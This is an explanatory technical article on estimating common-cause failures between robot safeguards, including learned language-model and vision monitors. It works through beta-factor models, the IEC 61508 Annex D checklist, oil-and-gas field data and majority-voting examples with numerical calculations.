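# Estimating common-cause failure between learned robot safeguards

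## What is a common-cause failure between robot safeguards?

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail from a shared cause. It matters most where engineers have installed a spare, since the spare helps little if the same cause disables both parts. For example, if two pressure sensors share one pipe fitting and solids plug it, both sensors stop registering the pressure. The nuclear industry has had written methods for such failures since 1975, and standards for safety equipment now routinely require some account of them.

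Robots that take instructions in ordinary language raise the same problem in a new form. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, turns the request into a plan. The robot also has several safeguards, which are components that can stop or change its actions to prevent harm. A safeguard is learned if its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules or equations that an engineer wrote. Builders combine safeguards in the hope that one will stop a harmful action that another misses. How well this works depends on how often the safeguards fail on the same occasions, which can't be measured by testing each one alone.

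Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote several competing definitions of common-cause failure and report that none is generally accepted. The nuclear industry's definition requires the failed states to exist together or within a short interval, while NASA's covers any time during the mission. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, requires concurrent failures in separate channels that bring the whole system down. Much of the disagreement is about timing. For robot safeguards, the natural window is a single dangerous occasion, because a plan checker's failure on Monday and a camera monitor's failure on Thursday do not combine to hurt someone.

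Rausand and Lundteigen also divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault (the solids in the pipe), and the coupling factor is the property that exposes several components to it (the one fitting). They treat cascading failures separately. A cascade would occur if a camera monitor relaxed its threshold whenever the plan checker had approved a plan, because a wrong approval would then spread from the checker to the monitor.

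### From instruction to motion

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot usually turns a request into movement, using the example "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen". The robot has a library of skills, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object. A language model composes a sequence of these skills, a perception model supplies the positions of objects, and a controller converts each skill into motor commands. Some newer robots skip the written plan and use a single network, called a vision-language-action model, to map camera images and words directly to actions, so a plan checker has little to check.

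A robot can have safeguards at each stage. Kim and colleagues propose a design in which monitors assess the outputs of perception, planning and control. A decision gate then screens the plan and can send it back, and an action gate limits or alters commands just before they reach the motors. They include both gates because a filter on speed and force cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular context, and a language model cannot react fast enough to prevent a collision.

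Their worked example is a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan still in its grip. They propose instead that the monitor convert the danger into a moving keep-out zone around the child, with a clearance of 1.0 metre because of the heat, rather than the 0.3 metres needed for collision alone. The action gate enforces the zone, and the robot sets the pan down farther away. The design is sensible, but it is a proposal and has not been trialled. It also creates a potential common-cause failure, because both gates now depend on the same monitor. If the monitor fails to register the child, nothing prompts the decision gate to block the action, and the action gate has no zone to enforce.

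Kim and colleagues want safeguards that share no parameters or training objectives with the models they guard, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this is hard to ensure when the safeguards are themselves large models, because even models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. They call for measures of shared failure risk but do not provide one.

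### A kitchen robot with three safeguards

A robot that cooks and clears up in a kitchen might have three safeguards. Safeguard A is a language-model plan checker, which screens each plan before the robot moves. Safeguard B is a vision-language scene monitor, a model trained on images and text together, which checks the camera feed and can halt the arm. Safeguard C is a speed-and-force limiter, which is conventional control software with no learned components.

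In safety engineering, a demand is an occasion that requires a safety function to act. For this robot, a hazardous demand is one that leads to harm unless at least one safeguard acts. A miss is a safeguard's failure to act on a hazardous demand, and a joint miss is a hazardous demand that every safeguard in the stack misses.

Suppose the robot plans to boil a pan of water and then set a plastic tray on the same hot ring. A could reject the plan from its text, and B could halt the arm when the tray comes over the ring. C can't help, because the tray can melt even if the robot moves slowly and gently. Only A and B can protect against demands like this one, so the calculations that follow include only them.

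In an invented example, A and B each miss 5% of such demands. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by A doesn't change the probability of a miss by B, the joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If B misses exactly the demands that A misses, the joint miss rate is 5%, so adding B doesn't reduce the miss rate at all.

NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, a chapter summary from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, converts this to events per year by multiplying the probability of failure on demand by the number of demands. The formula suits brief demands, but a fire pump, which has to start and then run for hours, needs an extra term. At 100 hazardous demands a year, there would be 0.25 joint misses a year, or one every four years, if the safeguards failed independently, and five a year if their failures overlapped completely. Two robots whose safeguards have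 identical test scores could therefore differ twentyfold in their rate of joint misses.

Real pairs will probably fall somewhere in between. For them, the useful quantity is B's miss rate on the demands that A has already missed. Multiplying it by A's miss rate gives the joint miss rate. If B misses 20% of the demands that A misses, the joint rate is 1%, or one event a year. B's overall miss rate can still be 5% if it misses about 4.2% of the demands that A catches, so nobody would notice the problem from B's own record. Functional safety, the branch of engineering behind IEC 61508, uses a similar measure called the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners.

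### What the single rates allow

Single miss rates do not fix the joint rate, but they do confine it. Write p_A and p_B for the two miss rates. Then

max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ P(A and B both miss) ≤ min(p_A, p_B).

The upper limit holds because every joint miss is a miss by both A and B, so joint misses cannot outnumber the misses of the better safeguard. The lower limit holds because the two sets of misses must overlap if together they total more than the number of demands. If A misses 60 of 100 demands and B misses 70, both must miss at least 30 of the same demands. If A and B each miss 5%, the sum of their miss rates minus one is negative, so the lower limit is zero and the joint rate can lie anywhere from 0% to 5%.

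Narrowing that range requires information about how the misses occur together. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, treats these limits, which go back to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet, as the best possible when only the individual rates are known. The proof represents each event as a layer over a line of length one, then rearranges the layers step by step until they overlap as much as the rates permit. The final arrangement is a valid probability distribution that reaches the limit.

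The upper limit does make C useful for hazards that all three safeguards can catch, such as the arm swinging fast towards a person. The joint miss rate on those hazards cannot exceed C's own miss rate, however much A and B have in common.

### Whether one safeguard is enough

All of this assumes a redundant arrangement, in which any one safeguard is enough to prevent the harm. In other systems, the failure of any one safeguard leaves the system unsafe. An analyst has to determine which arrangement applies before calculating anything, because overlap between safeguard failures makes harm more likely in a redundant system but less likely in the other kind.

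The reason is a short identity. The probability that at least one of two components fails equals the sum of their failure probabilities minus the probability that both fail. With the single rates held fixed, each joint failure removes one occasion from the count of occasions with any failure. For two components that each fail on 5% of occasions, the figures are these:

| How the failures fall | Both fail (harm if either is enough) | At least one fails (harm if both must hold) |
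|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 10% |
| Independently | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

Positive correlation means that the components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, which moves a system down the table. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk in the redundant column and overestimates it in the other column.

The physical layout doesn't reliably show which column applies. NTNU gives the example of three shutdown valves in series in a pipeline, which are redundant because any one of them can stop the flow. A and B also act in sequence, and they are redundant for the tray on the hot ring but not for every hazard. If a child walks in after A has approved the plan, A could not have caught that hazard, so only B's miss rate matters.

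A majority vote among three monitors can do worse than a single monitor. NTNU describes a system with three pressure transmitters that acts only when at least two of them signal. Three learned monitors in a robot could follow the same rule, each missing 5% of demands. Harm then follows when two or more miss the same demand. If the misses are independent, this happens on about 0.7% of demands. Salako's formula for the worst case gives 7.5%, because the monitors' 15 misses over 100 demands could fall two to a demand.

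*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) belongs in the all-must-hold column, because its system counts as safe only if the guarantees of all three layers hold. Its example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms, checks whether they have had enough to drink, and brings water. A user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent, permissions and house rules before any sensor reading comes in. An operational layer checks whether the robot has clearance to act given the present state of the building, and it blocks a visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls distance and force during the motion. No layer can do another's job, because each needs information that arrives at a different time.

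Write p_U, p_O and p_F for the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The bound that Bensalem and colleagues label B1 is

P(safe) ≥ max(0, p_U + p_O + p_F − 2).

In words: add the three probabilities and subtract two, and the system is at least that safe, whatever the dependence between layers. The floor corresponds to the worst arrangement, in which no two layers ever fail on the same occasion and every failure spoils a fresh one. Their B4 is an exact equation:

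P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU.

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee held, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds given that both earlier ones did. Multiplying along the chain does not require assuming that the guarantees are independent, but it does require estimating the conditional probabilities from paired records.

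With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, B1 gives 0.770, while multiplying them under independence gives 0.787. For B4, the paper assumes that the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, which raises the conditional probabilities to 0.94 and 0.96 and the result to 0.857. The paper reports no experiment, so the seven-point gap between the independence and B4 results shows how much dependence could matter but doesn't measure its effect on any robot.

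Bensalem and colleagues note that layers built on the same language model could fail together. They write that assuming independence overestimates the "joint failure probability", so the estimate is still valid but too cautious. This is right for their system if the correlation is positive, because by joint failure they mean that any layer fails. A joint miss in the kitchen means that every safeguard fails, and assuming independence underestimates the probability of that. A designer who applied their conclusion to a redundant stack would therefore believe the estimate was too high when it was too low.

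The most effective repair also differs between the two arrangements. When the care robot's operational layer drops from 0.90 to 0.75, B1 falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73. In a redundant stack, by contrast, a strong safeguard makes up for a weak one, because the joint miss rate can never exceed the better safeguard's own.

### Where joint misses come from

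A shared cause is a fault in something the safeguards have in common, such as a smeared lens on a camera that both use. Shared difficulty means that some cases, such as a clear glass lid on a wet worktop, tend to be hard for every safeguard. It produces joint misses even when the safeguards have no part in common.

Functional safety also distinguishes random hardware faults from systematic ones. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, random hardware failures result from physical faults such as wear and occur at unpredictable times. Systematic faults are errors in specification or design that cause a failure when a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Failures and Failure Classification* that IEC 61508 classifies software faults as systematic. Fixing a systematic fault requires changing the design or the process behind it, not just replacing the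 part with an identical one.

Most misses by a learned safeguard look systematic. A neural network does not wear out, and if B fails to recognise a glass lid today, it will probably fail on a similar image tomorrow. The 5% then mainly reflects how often the kitchen produces cases that B gets wrong, so a different kitchen could change both how often each safeguard misses and how often they miss together. Some randomness also comes from the models themselves, since a language model commonly picks its words partly at random, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that identical instructions can yield different plans.

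Duplication affects the two classes of fault differently. Running plan checker A on two computers protects the robot if one of them breaks down. But if A always gives the same verdict on the same plan, both copies will approve the same dangerous plans, and the miss rate will stay at 5%.

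## How does functional safety estimate common-cause failure in hardware?

Engineers can usually look up how often a single sensor or valve fails, because operators have counted such failures over many hours of service. Records of two failing together are much scarcer. Functional safety therefore treats the joint failure rate as a fraction of the single rate and estimates that fraction.

K. N. Fleming introduced this approach, the beta-factor model, in the 1970s. Rausand and Lundteigen date it to 1975, while Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, give 1974 and count 20 versions, including the original one for the nuclear industry. The model splits a component's hourly failure rate, λ, into two parts:

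λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The first part covers failures that affect the component alone, and the second covers failures that take out the whole redundant group.

When analysts have data on a specific shared cause, such as a plugged fitting that serves two pressure sensors, they can model it as a separate event instead of including it in β. Rausand and Lundteigen call this explicit modelling. β then covers the shared causes that lack separate data.

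### Two sensors and a yearly test

Suppose the kitchen robot's safeguard C includes a cut-out that removes power if the arm moves too fast. Two identical analogue sensors measure the speed, and either can trigger the cut-out. Each sensor is a channel, a path that can perform the safety function by itself. The arm moves too fast less than once a year, so a failed sensor can go unnoticed for months.

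Dangerous undetected failures matter most here. They stop a sensor from triggering the cut-out, and automatic checks don't reveal them, so they stay hidden until someone carries out a proof test, a periodic trial of the whole function. In this invented example, each sensor has one such failure per million hours, and the interval between proof tests, τ, is 8,760 hours, or one year.

The probability that a sensor has failed by t hours after a test is about λt. It rises steadily from zero to λτ, so its average over the year is λτ/2, or 0.0044. This is the average probability of failure on demand for a single channel.

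If the two sensors fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)². The average of t² over the interval is τ²/3, so the average probability for the pair is (λτ)²/3, or 0.000026. That is a third higher than the square of 0.0044 because the sensors are tested at the same time. Both are least likely to have failed just after a test and most likely just before the next one, so the shared schedule alone makes them fail together slightly more often.

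The beta factor adds a second term. Rausand and Lundteigen give the formula for two channels as

average probability ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

The first term repeats the independent calculation without the shared failures. The second treats the shared failures as failures of a single component, since one event disables both sensors. With β at 5%, the terms are 0.000023 and 0.000219.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand |
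|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 |
| Two sensors, independent | 0.000026 |
| Two sensors, β = 5% | 0.00024 |

The common-cause term makes up about 90% of the last figure. If the two sensors failed independently, adding the second would make the cut-out 171 times less likely to fail. With a β of 5%, the reduction is only 18-fold, and in this model it can never exceed 1/β, or 20-fold.

More reliable sensors would increase the common-cause share, because halving λ halves the common-cause term but cuts the independent term to a quarter. At the failure rate used here, the two terms are equal when β is about 0.6%, and the common-cause term is larger when β is above that.

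Fleming's model assumes identical channels. Rausand and Lundteigen describe using the geometric mean of the failure rates when channels differ, but warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the rates are similar. If one sensor fails ten times per million hours and the other 0.1 times, the geometric mean is one failure per million hours. A β of 15% then gives 0.15 joint failures per million hours, which is impossible because the better sensor fails only 0.1 times in total.

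The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from a cross-industry safety group, gives a fuller example of how much can depend on β. It covers a system that uses three pressure transmitters and shuts two valves when pressure gets too high. Either valve can stop the flow. The system's average failure probability is 0.00129, of which the valves account for 0.00105. The workshop uses a β of 10% for the valves, and about 90% of their figure comes from the common-cause term. Nearly three-quarters of the system's estimated failure probability therefore depends on that one value of β.

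That value can also decide which safety integrity level, or band of reliability, the system reaches under IEC 61508. Level 2 requires an average failure probability below 0.01, and level 3 requires one below 0.001. At 0.00129, the system is in level 2. With a valve β of 5% and everything else unchanged, the total would be about 0.0008, which meets level 3. According to the workshop, practitioners typically use the most conservative β values without proper evaluation.

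### The Annex D checklist

Annex D of IEC 61508-6 offers a way to choose β for a particular design. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of that part of the standard, gives the complete scoring. The draft has 39 questions, whereas Rausand and Lundteigen count 37 in the 2010 edition, so some details have changed, but the range of possible results is the same.

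The analyst scores the sensors, the logic and the actuators separately because they face different conditions. The analyst answers a list of questions about whether the design or its upkeep includes particular defences, and each yes adds points to a column labelled X, a column labelled Y, or both. The X column is for defences that work better when the system also tests itself automatically, and the Y column is for those that self-testing doesn't improve.

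There are two columns because many common-cause failures don't strike every channel at once. In the draft's example, a cooling fan fails and all the channels begin to overheat, but at different rates, so the second channel may fail tens of minutes after the first. A self-test that catches the first failure can shut the machine down in that time. Differences between the channels tend to lengthen this delay, so using two different physical principles for sensing earns 7.5 points, all in X. Training maintenance staff about common-cause failures earns 0.5 points in X and 4.5 in Y.

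The two speed sensors might score as follows, using the draft's points for sensors:

| Question group | Defence in place | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Separate signal cables and circuit boards | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | Different people maintain each channel at different times | 2.5 | 0 |
| Complexity and maturity | Techniques proven for over five years; conservatively rated parts | 3.0 | 1.0 |
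| Assessment and analysis | Design reviews consider common-cause failures | 0 | 3.0 |
| Procedures | Staggered maintenance, with checks in between | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Competence | Designers trained in common-cause failures | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Environmental control | Operation within the tested temperature and humidity range | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Environmental testing | Tests for heat, shock, vibration and electrical interference | 10.0 | 10.0 |
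| Total | | 26.0 | 22.5 |

For failures that self-tests can't detect, the score is S = X + Y, which here is 48.5. The analyst then reads β from this table:

| Score | β for sensors or actuators | β for logic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 10% | 5% |
| 45 to 70 | 5% | 2% |
| 70 to 120 | 2% | 1% |
| 120 or above | 1% | 0.5% |

The speed sensors get a β of 5%.

Failures that self-tests do detect get a separate value, β_D. Its score is S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y, where Z is the credit for diagnostics. For sensors, Z is 2.0 if the tests find at least 99% of faults and run more often than every two hours, and zero if they run less than once a week. Logic gets full credit only if its tests repeat within a minute, and none if the interval exceeds five minutes. Z is also zero unless a detected fault triggers a shutdown, or an equally safe response, before the remaining channels can fail.

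If the speed sensors' self-tests find 90% of faults and run every hour, Z is 1.5. S_D is then 26 × 2.5 + 22.5, or 87.5, which gives a β_D of 2%. The total rate of dangerous common-cause failures is βλ_DU + β_Dλ_DD, where λ_DU is the rate of undetected dangerous failures in one channel and λ_DD is the rate of detected ones.

Because the table assigns β in steps, some large improvements don't change it. If the designer replaced one speed sensor with a type that works on a different physical principle, S would rise to 56 but β would stay at 5%. Leaving out the environmental tests would lower S to 28.5 and double β to 10%. Near a boundary, a tiny difference in score can change β. One of the draft's examples lists β as 2% for a score of 44.5, although the draft's table gives 5% for any score below 45.

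Rausand and Lundteigen also find many of the questions ambiguous, even for designers, and the scores somewhat arbitrary. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024), which adds 33 questions, similarly criticises the standard for giving no basis for the points. The 1997 draft acknowledged that there were no known data on hardware common-cause failures that could calibrate the method, and that the tables rested on "engineering judgement".

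### What the checklist leaves out

Annex D covers common-cause failures in hardware only. IEC's 1997 draft explains that β multiplies the rate of random hardware failure, and that a calculation based on this rate can't reflect the complexity of the software. It also says that modelling systematic failures, such as software failures, is not feasible. Another part of the standard instead prescribes development methods meant to keep software-related common-cause failures acceptably rare. The draft says the checklist should not be used to obtain an overall failure rate that includes software.

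Even for hardware, it's not obvious why joint failures should be proportional to random ones. The draft calls the justification for a direct relationship "tenuous", but says a correlation appears in practice, probably for indirect reasons. Equipment that breaks often needs more repairs, and each repair is another chance for a technician to make the same mistake on every channel. Complex equipment has more parts to break and is harder to understand, so more design errors go unnoticed.

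IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a committee draft of the third edition, and voting on it closed on 6 June 2025. As of April 2026, its catalogue entry listed it as not published and gave a publication date of 6 October 2026. The draft adds methods for estimating β within a circuit board and within a complex semiconductor chip, and guidance on estimating failure rates from field data. It also uses a two-legged nursing robot to illustrate several layers of protection against a collision. But the title of Annex D still limits the annex to "hardware-related common cause failures".

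### Betas from field data

The checklist's values can be tested against field records. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities for the research organisation SINTEF (*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, 2015). They worked with each facility's engineers to identify dangerous undetected failures. They counted a common-cause event when similar components had failed from the same cause and the failures were discovered in the same test or at about the same time.

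| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Failures in common-cause events | Common-cause events | Suggested β | β in SINTEF's 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 4 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 6 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 5 | 15% | 7% |
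| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 8 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 9 | 15% | 6% |

Every suggested value is at least 1.5 times the handbook figure and above 10%, the highest β that Annex D allows for sensors and actuators. Annex D's method descends from a 1987 checklist by R. A. Humphreys, which could give values as high as 30%. Hauge and colleagues wonder whether 30% is too high for modern equipment, but conclude that 10% may be too low for some facilities and component types. They couldn't check the values for logic components because none of the facilities tracked them separately.

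The difference can change a system's rating. In the 61508 Association's example, the handbook's 5% for shutdown valves would put the system in level 3, but the field value of 12% would put it back in level 2. For the robot's speed sensors, a β of 15% instead of 5% would nearly triple the average failure probability, to 0.00068. A transmitter on an oil platform is only loosely comparable to a speed sensor in a kitchen, so this only indicates how far off a checklist value could be.

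The field estimates depend heavily on how one counts failures. The level transmitters had 54 dangerous undetected failures, of which 41 occurred alone and 13 occurred in three events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Counting failed components gives 13/54, or 24%. Treating each event as a pair of failures gives 6/47, or 13%. A third method estimates the probability that, when one transmitter fails, another particular transmitter in its group fails with it. The records did not say how the transmitters were grouped, but if every group is assumed to contain nine, this method gives 18%. Hauge and colleagues gave most weight to the third method, then adjusted the results by judgement and settled on 15% for all transmitters.

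They counted two valves failing together as a common-cause event even when neither was a backup for the other. This raises β, because some of those events would not have defeated a redundant pair. They also left out failures from one cause that were discovered in different test intervals, which lowers β. For shutdown valves, the estimates ranged from 5% at one site to 40% at another, and at one facility every dangerous undetected failure of a fire damper belonged to a common-cause event. An average β may therefore be a poor guide to any single site.

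Mistakes often caused the events, rather than wear. Nineteen shutdown valves closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed. Eleven more failed because someone had installed valves that open on failure where the design needed valves that close. Hauge and colleagues attribute 45% of the shutdown valves' common-cause problems to design, 35% to operation, maintenance and modifications, and 20% to the environment, though they describe this weighting as subjective. Many of these faults are systematic, so a β estimated from field data reflects some of the faults that a random failure rate would leave out.

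Some joint failures had such a specific source that β was not a suitable way to model them. At one facility, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. One recently overhauled hydraulic unit powered all of them, and air had probably remained in the lines. Hauge and colleagues say that an analyst should ideally model such a unit as a separate source of failure.

### Three or more channels

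The basic beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. Under that assumption, adding a third speed sensor while β stays at 5% reduces the average failure probability only from 0.00024 to 0.00022, because the common-cause term stays the same. Govardhan Rao and colleagues reviewed the models and concluded that the basic model works well for two channels but predicts lower reliability than operators observe in more redundant systems.

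It also gives the same common-cause term whether the cut-out needs a signal from one of the three sensors or from two. But a cause that disables exactly two sensors would defeat only the cut-out that needs two signals. Three other models can represent such partial failures.

The multiple-beta model, which Per Hokstad developed at SINTEF, uses a separate β for each additional failure. The first, β, is the probability that a second channel fails given that one has failed. The next, β₂, is the probability that a third fails given that two have. If Q is the average failure probability of one channel, the common-cause term is β₂βQ when any one of three channels is enough, and (3 − 2β₂)βQ when two must work. SINTEF's method sets β₂ at 0.5, based on expert judgement. With that value, the third speed sensor halves the common-cause term to 0.00011 if one signal is enough, but doubles it to 0.00044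 if the cut-out needs two.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-6 makes a simpler correction, multiplying β by a factor that depends on the arrangement. The factor for a two-out-of-three arrangement is 1.5, compared with 2.0 in SINTEF's method. In The 61508 Association's example, this factor raises the transmitters' β from 10% to 15%. The whole system's risk reduction factor drops only from 777 to 717, because the valves account for most of the system's probability of failure.

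The alpha-factor model counts failure events instead of component failures. Each alpha is the fraction of events that disable a given number of channels. Of the 44 level-transmitter events, 41 disabled one transmitter, two disabled two, and one disabled nine. If the transmitters did belong to groups of nine, the corresponding alphas would be 93%, 5% and 2%. Unlike a single β, the alphas distinguish the failure of a pair from the loss of a whole group.

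In the binomial failure rate model, shocks such as voltage surges arrive at random, and each channel independently has the same probability of failing in a shock. Rausand and Lundteigen work through a case with three channels, one shock per 100,000 hours on average and a 20% chance that a shock disables any given channel. Each shock has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of disabling all three channels and a 10.4% chance of disabling at least two. When the channels' independent failures are included, the average failure probability over a yearly test interval is 0.00037 if the system needs only one working channel and 0.0065 if it needs two.

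The model is easy to use once the shock rate is known, but the rate is hard to find because it has to include shocks that every channel survived. A log that lists only failures omits those shocks.

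## Can the beta factor and its checklist be applied to learned components?

Engineers can apply the beta factor to learned safeguards if they redefine it as a share of misses instead of a share of an hourly failure rate. The checklist transfers less well. Most of its questions have useful counterparts for learned components, but no data support the points given for each answer.

The hourly rate has to be dropped because a learned safeguard doesn't break at a particular moment. A speed sensor works until it fails, then stays failed until someone repairs it. Scene monitor B can overlook a plastic tray above a hot ring at 10:00 and correctly halt the arm for a child at 10:01, with no repair in between. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) traces such errors to weaknesses in the trained model that are exposed only by certain inputs, called triggering conditions. The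 miss rate therefore depends on those inputs, not on the time since the last proof test.

Annex D's credit for self-testing is also unjustified here, because it relies on a delay between one channel's failure and the next. If A and B misjudge the same demand, they do so within seconds of each other. A self-test of the memory and processor will find no fault in either safeguard.

Copies share every weakness of the original, as with plan checker A on two computers. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis* (2020), on nuclear control systems, treats duplicated software as a possible common-cause failure whether the copies are in the same unit, neighbouring units or separate divisions of the plant. Robot safeguards are also copied across a fleet. If a manufacturer installs the same B in a thousand kitchens, a tray that causes an error in one copy will probably cause it in the others.

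The hourly method still applies to the cameras and computers that the safeguards run on. If that hardware were as reliable as the pair of speed sensors in the earlier example, its joint failures would affect about 0.02% of demands. The learned components are likely to add far more joint failures than that.

### Beta per demand

Suppose that a shared event defeats both safeguards on a fraction c of hazardous demands. On the remaining demands, each safeguard misses independently with probability q. The miss rate of either safeguard, p, and the joint miss rate are then

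p = c + (1 − c)q

joint miss rate = c + (1 − c)q².

The per-demand beta, β = c/p, is the share of a safeguard's misses that come from the shared event. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses the same definition for AI systems that audit other AI systems.

In the kitchen, A and B each miss 5% of demands. With a β of 10%, the shared event makes both miss 0.5% of demands. Each safeguard's independent miss rate, q, has to be about 4.5% to bring its total to 5%. Independent misses then coincide on another 0.2% of demands, so the joint miss rate is 0.7%.

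| β | Joint misses from the shared event | Joint misses by coincidence | Joint miss rate | Share of A's misses that B also misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.23% | 0.48% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 0.20% | 0.70% | 14% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.06% | 2.6% | 51% |
| 100% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

At 100 hazardous demands a year, the joint miss rate in percent equals the expected number of joint misses per year. In the earlier example, B misses 20% of the demands that A misses, which corresponds to a β of about 16%.

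A β of 5% nearly doubles the joint miss rate here, whereas it raised the speed sensors' joint failure probability ninefold. The increase is smaller because the learned safeguards miss so often that even independent misses coincide fairly regularly. As with the speed sensors, β matters more as the components get better. If both safeguards improved to a 1% miss rate and β stayed at 5%, the joint miss rate would fall to 0.059%, and the shared event would cause 85% of it.

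When the two safeguards have different miss rates, β has to be applied to a single rate. This should be the lower one, because the shared event makes both safeguards miss and so can't happen more often than the better one misses. If A misses 5% of demands and B misses 20%, a β of 50% puts the shared event at 2.5% of demands. Applying β to the geometric mean of the two rates can put the shared event above the better safeguard's miss rate, which is impossible.

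Ghanem and Al-Bander roughly estimate β for learned components. They use a published finding that when nine language models from seven families judged other models' output, their votes were equivalent to about two independent votes. Assuming a miss rate of 10%, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate a β of about 46%, compared with Annex D's range of 0.5% to 5% for logic. In the kitchen, a β of 46% would mean 2.4 joint misses a year.

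The judges were grading text, so the figure is weak evidence of how often robot safeguards fail together. It is also the highest value the data allow. The same overlap between pairs of judges could arise without any shared event, because some cases are harder than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the two explanations for reviewers that each miss 10% of faults. Under both, the joint miss rate is about 4.9% for two reviewers. For nine reviewers, it is 4.64% under the shared-event model and 0.94% under the varying-difficulty model. A β fitted to a pair of safeguards can therefore be accurate for that pair but badly wrong for a larger stack.

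A per-demand β also holds only for a particular kind of kitchen, so any stated value needs an operational profile, meaning the mix of situations the robot meets in use.

### Three models and a vote

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied a split of this kind to three language models that vote in a chemical lookup system rather than a robot. The system returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for a chemical, such as a warning that a liquid is flammable. The three models read images of the same web page, and the system keeps each statement that a majority reports.

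Their shared fraction, γ, is the part of the strongest model's failure probability that comes from a shared cause, which defeats all three models at once. Otherwise the models fail independently, and the calculation counts a system failure when at least two do. Tunctürk and colleagues also let the voting step itself fail. If the voter fails with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability Φ, then

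P(system fails) = v + (1 − v)Φ.

The system can never fail less often than the voter, however many models they add.

They ran nine substances through each model ten times. None of the models failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The table gives the failures on the other seven, along with estimated failure probabilities for a mix in which 80% of substances have several statements. The ranges come from varying the prior assumptions and leave out sampling error.

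| System | Failures on substances with several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, as observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

Majority voting was much safer than relying on either of the weaker models, but it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. Two wrong models can outvote a correct one. According to the calculation, this causes most system failures, since the strongest model rarely fails.

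That also explains why γ hardly mattered. With a voter that fails once in 1,000 demands, raising γ from 0 to 1 moved the calculated range only from 3.6–6.2% to 3.6–7.2%, because even GPT-5-mini's total failure probability is small. The voter's failure rate mattered more. At 5%, the range rose to 8.3–10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone. The result for γ applies only to groups where one member is much better than the rest. For three monitors that each miss 5% of demands, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 would increase the failure rate of a majority vote from 0.7% to 2.7%.

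The vote failed less often than calculated. If the two weaker models failed independently, both would fail in about three runs, but this never happened. This is only weak evidence that their failures are unrelated, because all of Gemini's came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three. With seven substances, the two models would fail on different ones four times in seven by chance. The vote's single failure occurred when a server error removed Gemini's answer and Qwen left out a statement that GPT-5-mini had reported. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range for the vote (4.8–40.7%) overlapped heavily with the range for the best model (0.4–33.5%).

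In the kitchen, either A or B can stop the arm without a vote, so a weak B can't overrule a correct A. But both rely on the same part to carry their stop signals to the motors. If that part fails on 0.5% of demands, the joint miss rate at a β of 5% doubles from 0.48% to 0.97%. Anyone estimating β for a stack should also estimate that part's failure rate.

### Checklist questions for learned parts

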